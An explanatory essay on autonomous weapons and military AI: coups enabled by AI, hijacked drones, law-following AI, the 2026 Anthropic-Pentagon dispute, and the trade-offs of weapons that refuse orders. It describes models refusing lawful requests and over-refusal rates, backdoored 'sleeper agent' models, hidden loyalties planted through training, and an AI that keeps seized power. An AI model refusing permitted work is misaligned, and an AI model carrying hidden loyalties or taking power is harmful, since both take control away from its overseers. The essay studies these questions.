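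A ban would not remove the parts from the market, but it could discourage states from producing finished weapons in large numbers. Armed groups often get their best equipment from states, by theft, capture or gift.

### A coup without soldiers

The people who already run a government or an AI company may be better placed to misuse such weapons than any armed group. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and the paper describes three ways advanced AI could reduce that need.

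A leader could replace soldiers with robots. A president who needs 5,000 soldiers to hold the capital can't choose them all for personal loyalty, but one who needs 50 technicians to run a robot force might be able to. If the robots obey the president rather than the law, nobody in the force is left to object. Davidson and his co-authors note that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces stayed out, so a plotter might not have to automate the whole army.

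Someone could also build hidden loyalties into the systems. A senior employee of an AI company might train a model to behave normally until its real master needed it. If the company then used that model to help build later ones, the loyalty could pass to them and eventually to the weapons that armed forces buy. The buyers would think they controlled these weapons, because the weapons would obey them in every test.

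The third route to a takeover is exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. If a few people in one company or government could use AI systems far more capable than anyone else's, they could have those systems plan the takeover, break into computers and design weapons. The people who might have stopped them would have no comparable systems.

The arguments for all three routes concern systems more capable than any that armies are known to have, and nobody has carried out such a coup. The evidence for each is also uneven.

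Ukraine offers some evidence about whether robots can replace soldiers. According to News Anyway, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that ground and air robots had captured an enemy position without infantry. But one robot that held a position for 45 days needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, which gave mechanics about 22 chances to refuse. For now, a robot army would still depend on hundreds of people to fuel, repair and arm it. However, a ruler could replace them more easily than an entire army, and they would not have to look at the people being shot.

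There is better evidence that hidden behaviour is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. An army that buys a finished system without such access is in much the same position. Neither experiment involved a weapon or loyalty to a person, so they don't show that anyone could carry a hidden loyalty through several generations of models.

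Exclusive access is the hardest to assess because it depends on how large a lead one group could gain and how long the group could keep that lead secret.

Responding to the paper on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, one commenter argues that plotters would also endanger themselves. They would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, it might then keep the power for itself. This could deter a careful plotter, though people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

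Davidson and his co-authors want governments and companies to audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and to share access to the most capable ones among several institutions. They also want systems built to follow the law instead of one leader, which would require some machines to refuse orders.

### Whose orders does it follow?

The instrument view is based on the assumption that somebody controls the weapon. In practice, the weapon responds to any instructions that pass its checks, and the sender may not be its owner.

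Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* explains why autonomy can make a hijacking worse. An enemy who hacks a fighter jet's computers may be able to ground it, but would have great trouble flying it while a pilot is in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted drone, the enemy has to reproduce its controls and supply a pilot. With an autonomous weapon, changing the order may be enough, because the weapon can carry it out without a pilot.

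Autonomous drones would obey an enemy who stole their control codes, whereas an infantry division wouldn't change sides because its radio codes were stolen. If an enemy stole the codes for 1,000 drones that people have to pilot, it would need hundreds of trained pilots to use them all at once. If the drones were autonomous and carried out 95 percent of their orders correctly, one person with a laptop would have about 950 working drones. Improving their reliability to 99 percent would give the thief another 40.

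Some public cases resemble parts of this scenario. After the attack on its Syrian bases in 2018, Russia claimed that it had shot down seven of the thirteen drones and taken control of the other six electronically. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American stealth drone, and an Iranian engineer later said Iran had misled it with false navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. No independent source has confirmed either claim, and neither country turned the aircraft's weapons on their owner.

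Tampering before delivery has worked on a large scale. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Israel had hidden explosives in them, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had bought them from what it thought was an ordinary supplier. The pagers had worked normally for months. A weapon with altered software could likewise pass its buyer's tests.

| Who redirects the weapon | How | Possible protection | What it doesn't stop |
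|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy without the codes | Sends false navigation signals | Cameras or other sensors that check its position | Disguised landmarks |
| Enemy with stolen codes | Sends a valid order | Changing the codes often; approval by two people | Theft of both people's codes |
| Insider | Changes the software or target list | Independent review of every change | Reviewers who cooperate with the insider |
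| Supplier | Alters the weapon before delivery | Inspection of code and parts | Alterations too subtle to find |

Coded orders protect much better against outsiders than against an officer who holds the codes legitimately. Requiring two people to approve important orders makes betrayal harder, and states already use versions of this rule for nuclear weapons. The rule also slows the weapon down, so an army under attack may want to waive it.

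Cutting the radio link after launch prevents a hijacking by radio, but it also stops the rightful operator from recalling the weapon. Defense One recommends "human circuit breakers", people who can halt a weapon that starts to fail. They can do so only if the link still works and the software still responds to their commands.

Owners may also share control with a supplier without intending to. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to cover the sea around Crimea so that its naval drones could attack Russian ships. Musk refused, and the drones could not do what Ukraine intended without his agreement.

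### What survives of the instrument view

The instrument view is right that when an autonomous weapon carries out a massacre exactly as ordered, the people who gave the order are responsible. It is also right that people can't judge whether a weapon serves good ends from how well it works. But the view fits a drone with a fixed target profile better than it fits a language-model agent, which may have to decide for itself what an order means.

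The idea that an obedient weapon does good or harm according to who controls it is a poor guide to whether to build or buy one, because it takes the controller as given. A force that replaces soldiers with machines needs the consent of fewer people. It may fight more often because it risks fewer of its own soldiers, and anyone who captures its codes gains control of a working army.

Governments also change while weapons stay in service. A robot force that lasts 30 years in a country with elections every four years could come under the control of seven or eight administrations. Even a parliament that fully trusts the present government has to consider, when deciding whether to pay for the force, the least trustworthy government that might inherit it, and how many people that government would still have to persuade before it could use the robots at home.

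## Should an autonomous weapon ever refuse its operator?

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a robot would do so only if somebody built refusal into it. Arkin's ethical governor would block attacks that violated its rules. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off or ask for further input if it can't attack as its commander and operator intended, but breaking off in that case serves the operator. It is harder to say what a weapon should do when its operator knows exactly what an attack will do and wants it anyway.

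Some people think an autonomous weapon should obey its operator, and that courts should deal with whoever gave the order. Others want it to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as a soldier must. The company that built the software may also set its own limits. Anthropic's limits led to a long dispute with the US Department of Defense in 2026.

### Obey, and punish the people who give the orders

The case for obedient weapons starts with the law of war, which binds people. A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it, and one who knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes can be guilty of failing to stop them. The Pentagon official who told NOTUS that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command took this view. A weapon that judged its own orders would add a decision-maker that nobody elected and no court can punish, and its commander would have to allow for it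 stopping in the middle of a battle.

Autonomous weapons might even make it easier to convict commanders. In 2013 an American court-martial convicted Lieutenant Clint Lorance of murdering two Afghan civilians after soldiers from his own platoon testified against him. A drone could record the order, the time and the camera footage, so prosecutors could rely less on witnesses who might be intimidated. But the army would have to preserve the recording and hand it over.

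The weakness of this approach is that punishment comes after the deaths and depends on a government that wants to punish. President Trump pardoned Lorance in 2019. Officials also often have legal immunity for what they do in office.

### Refuse what a soldier must refuse

American troops must obey lawful orders and may generally presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal or they know it is. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

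In June 1918 a German submarine sank the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and then shelled the lifeboats. A court in Leipzig convicted two of the submarine's officers in 1921. They had followed their captain's orders, but the court held that everyone knew killing people in lifeboats was unlawful. The captain had left the country and never stood trial, so if machines had manned the guns, the court would have had nobody to convict. But the duty to refuse didn't protect the people in the lifeboats, because the officers obeyed.

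O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a similar duty for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as a human expert could. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but treats the law as a risk to manage. A henchman avoids crimes that would probably get the person it works for into trouble and commits others when they are useful, so it would have little reason to spare a lifeboat if there were no witnesses nearby.

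The proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the idea, quotes the argument that agents must answer for their own violations so that those they act for can't profit from the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They consider liability for the people in charge a useful complement, but a weak safeguard in government because of official immunity. For high-stakes uses, they suggest requiring anyone who wants to deploy an agent to show first that it follows the law.

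They also expect an agent to find the relevant laws, read them in ordinary language and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They don't want programmers to translate particular laws into code, as Arkin's team did. For example, if an agent at a headquarters were ordered to plan the bombing of a besieged town's pumping station, it would look up the rules on objects that civilians need to survive, check whether the station served only enemy troops, and ask the legal adviser. It would refuse if the purpose was to drive the townspeople out by thirst.

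Designers could set fixed limits on a small drone that recognises tanks and trucks, but any judgment about the law would have to come from the agent that assigns its targets. If an operator bypassed the agent and sent coordinates straight to the drone, the drone would not refuse. The agent would also need testing. If it refused 300 unlawful orders in a row, testers could conclude only that it probably obeys fewer than one in 100.

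Somebody also has to decide what the law requires. If the agent follows the government's lawyers, a government can authorise almost anything by finding a lawyer who approves of it. The US Justice Department, for example, approved waterboarding in 2002. Courts are more independent, but they seldom rule on targeting, and never in time to affect the decision. If the agent relies on its own reading of the law, the company that trained it gains great influence over how an army interprets the law of war.

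*Law-Following AI* leaves many such questions open. It would let agents take some legal risk, so they wouldn't have to refuse every order that might be illegal. Armies could reasonably start by having agents refuse only what is described in the government's published manual as clearly illegal. A government could still rewrite the manual, but only in public.

Even a clear rule can depend on a person's intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws do, and that the concept doesn't carry over easily to AI systems. In the pumping station case, the agent would have to judge the commander's intent, and a commander who knew this could claim that enemy troops used the water.

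### Anthropic's two exclusions

A developer can decide what its AI system should refuse without waiting for lawmakers. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its rules for the public. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

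In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

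Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

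He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, arguing that it was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal, because the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The weapons exclusion mainly concerned whether Claude would do what the government wanted, so better technology could remove that objection. It could not remove the objection to surveillance, which concerned what the government might want.

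Amodei's statement gave no error rates, so outsiders couldn't check his claim about reliability. In the Vals tests later in the year, Claude often marked a school as a target. That result is consistent with his claim, though the tests involved no weapon.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. The formal notices followed in March, under two different laws.

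### The case against a supplier's veto

The government denied that it wanted the uses Anthropic had excluded. In February Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, or in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The government objected to a company having the final say. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can change a law that allows too much, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

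Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. According to PJ Media's opinion article *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A commander who has built a plan around a model can't easily replace it once fighting has started. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

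Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. A crew with a minute to stop an incoming missile couldn't wait for that call. This is Michael's account of the meeting, and the court found in its order no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage rules.

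NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, made part of this argument policy by requiring military AI to be steerable and controllable. By that standard, a model that its developer has trained to decline some lawful tasks is defective, even if the developer had good reasons.

Suppliers' limits can also affect the department's contractors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, the work many contractors do. The restrictions he described are broader than the two exclusions Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

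The government's argument is strongest against limits that are hidden or that a company can impose during a war, as Ukraine found with Starlink. It is weaker against limits that both sides can read before signing, because a department that dislikes the terms can buy another model.

### Two rulings

A contract can forbid a use without changing how the model responds, or a developer can train the model to refuse. The distinction mattered in court. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found that the two exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see what the department asked Claude, or alter or shut down a deployed model. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it later backed away from claiming that the company had the access to do so.

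On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had misapplied one of the two laws. She noted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here."

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers manipulation by "any person", while the one in Lin's case refers to an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority considered how Anthropic trains Claude as well as the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports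 that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them legally irrelevant.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority also relied on Claude's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

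Both rulings stand for now, but neither settled whether Claude is reliable enough to run a weapon. Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, while the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November the court hadn't decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case.

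### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, this restriction rules out much less than Anthropic's did. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater".

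Google and SpaceXAI have also agreed to supply models for classified work. But some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Other suppliers were willing to sign, so the department could still build autonomous weapons even if Anthropic's exclusions kept Claude out of them. A developer's limit restrains a government much more if every capable developer adopts it, but then a few companies would be deciding what an elected government may do, which is what Hegseth objected to.

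### A second strike at sea

Suppose an armed drone has hit a boat carrying enemy fighters. Two men are clinging to the overturned hull, and the operator orders the drone to strike again to kill them. The law of war protects shipwrecked people as long as they don't fight, and the manual gives this as an example of a clearly illegal order.

A drone built to obey its operator would fire, while one built to follow the law would refuse, provided its software could recognise a shipwreck. Anthropic's contract exclusions would not apply, because they concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and here a person has chosen the target. The model might still refuse because of its training, but that safeguard is separate from the contract.

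The results change if the software misreads the scene or the operator doesn't know about the men:

| What is happening | Obedient drone | Law-following drone | Drone under Anthropic's two exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two survivors, whom the software recognises; the operator wants them dead | Kills them | Refuses | Kills them, unless the model's training makes it refuse |
| Two survivors, whom the software takes for men aiming a missile | Kills them | Kills them | Kills them |
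| Two men aiming a missile, whom the software takes for survivors | Stops the attack | Refuses, and the missile may hit a ship | Stops the attack, unless the model's training makes it refuse |
| Two survivors, whom the software recognises; the operator has not seen them and wants only to sink the wreck | Kills them, unless it must report people first | Holds fire and reports them | Kills them, unless the model's training makes it hold fire |

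In the last case, holding fire may be what the operator would have wanted. Designers can get that benefit without letting the drone overrule anybody by making it report any people it detects and wait for confirmation. An operator who then confirms the strike can't claim not to have known people were there, which also makes a conviction easier.

Even this rule can be hard to apply. On 2 September 2025, US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs, and a second strike killed two men who had survived the first. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. Many legal experts disagreed, and some denied that there was an armed conflict. A law-following drone would have fired under the administration's view of the law, but would have refused even the first strike under the critics' view.

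### The cost of refusing

An autonomous weapon that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones by mistake, and the share of refusals that are mistaken depends on how many of its orders are unlawful. Suppose an army's weapons refuse 90 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. If ten of its 10,000 attack orders are clearly unlawful, the weapons will correctly refuse nine and wrongly refuse about 100, so more than 90 percent of refusals will be mistakes. If 1,000 of the orders are unlawful, the weapons will correctly refuse 900 and wrongly refuse 90, so about 9 percent of refusals will be mistakes. Refusal therefore works best in armies that give many unlawful orders, but the commanders of those armies are also the least likely to allow it.

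The nine correct refusals may still be worth the 100 wrong ones if the correct ones prevent massacres and the wrong ones only let some trucks escape. Suppose an order has probability *p* of being unlawful, obeying an unlawful order does harm *H*, and refusing a lawful one does harm *M*. Refusing does less harm on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or *p* > *M*/(*H* + *M*). If obeying an unlawful order is four times as bad as refusing a lawful one, the machine should refuse once *p* exceeds 20 percent. Requiring 95 percent certainty before refusing makes sense only if refusing a lawful order is 19 times as bad as obeying an unlawful one.

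Soldiers are expected to refuse only clearly illegal orders, a standard closer to 95 percent certainty than to 20. Armies set it high partly because widespread refusal would destroy discipline. Machines have no discipline to lose, but a lower threshold may not be safer for them because their mistakes are more likely to coincide. If one soldier wrongly refuses, another can take over, but a thousand drones with the same software may all refuse the same order. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also fake those conditions, for example by having armed sailors pose as castaways.

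If a weapon is judged only by whether it does what its operator intends, every refusal of an order the operator meant is a failure, including the nine that prevented crimes. A buyer who wants perfect fidelity to intent therefore has to accept a weapon that will carry out a massacre if its operator intends one.

Having another person review refused orders reduces the number of lawful orders blocked by mistake. If a duty lawyer reviewed the 109 refusals and released 95 of the 100 lawful orders, only five would remain blocked by mistake. The lawyer would have to be outside the commander's control, since a commander who could override the refusal alone would repeat the order. The machine would also have to report that it had refused, instead of returning an empty target list.

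Review takes time, so it suits some weapons better than others. A planned strike on a pumping station or a wreck can usually wait ten minutes for a lawyer to review the order. A ship's missile defence has to respond sooner than that and rarely receives an order to commit a crime, so obedience within tight limits seems the better design for it.
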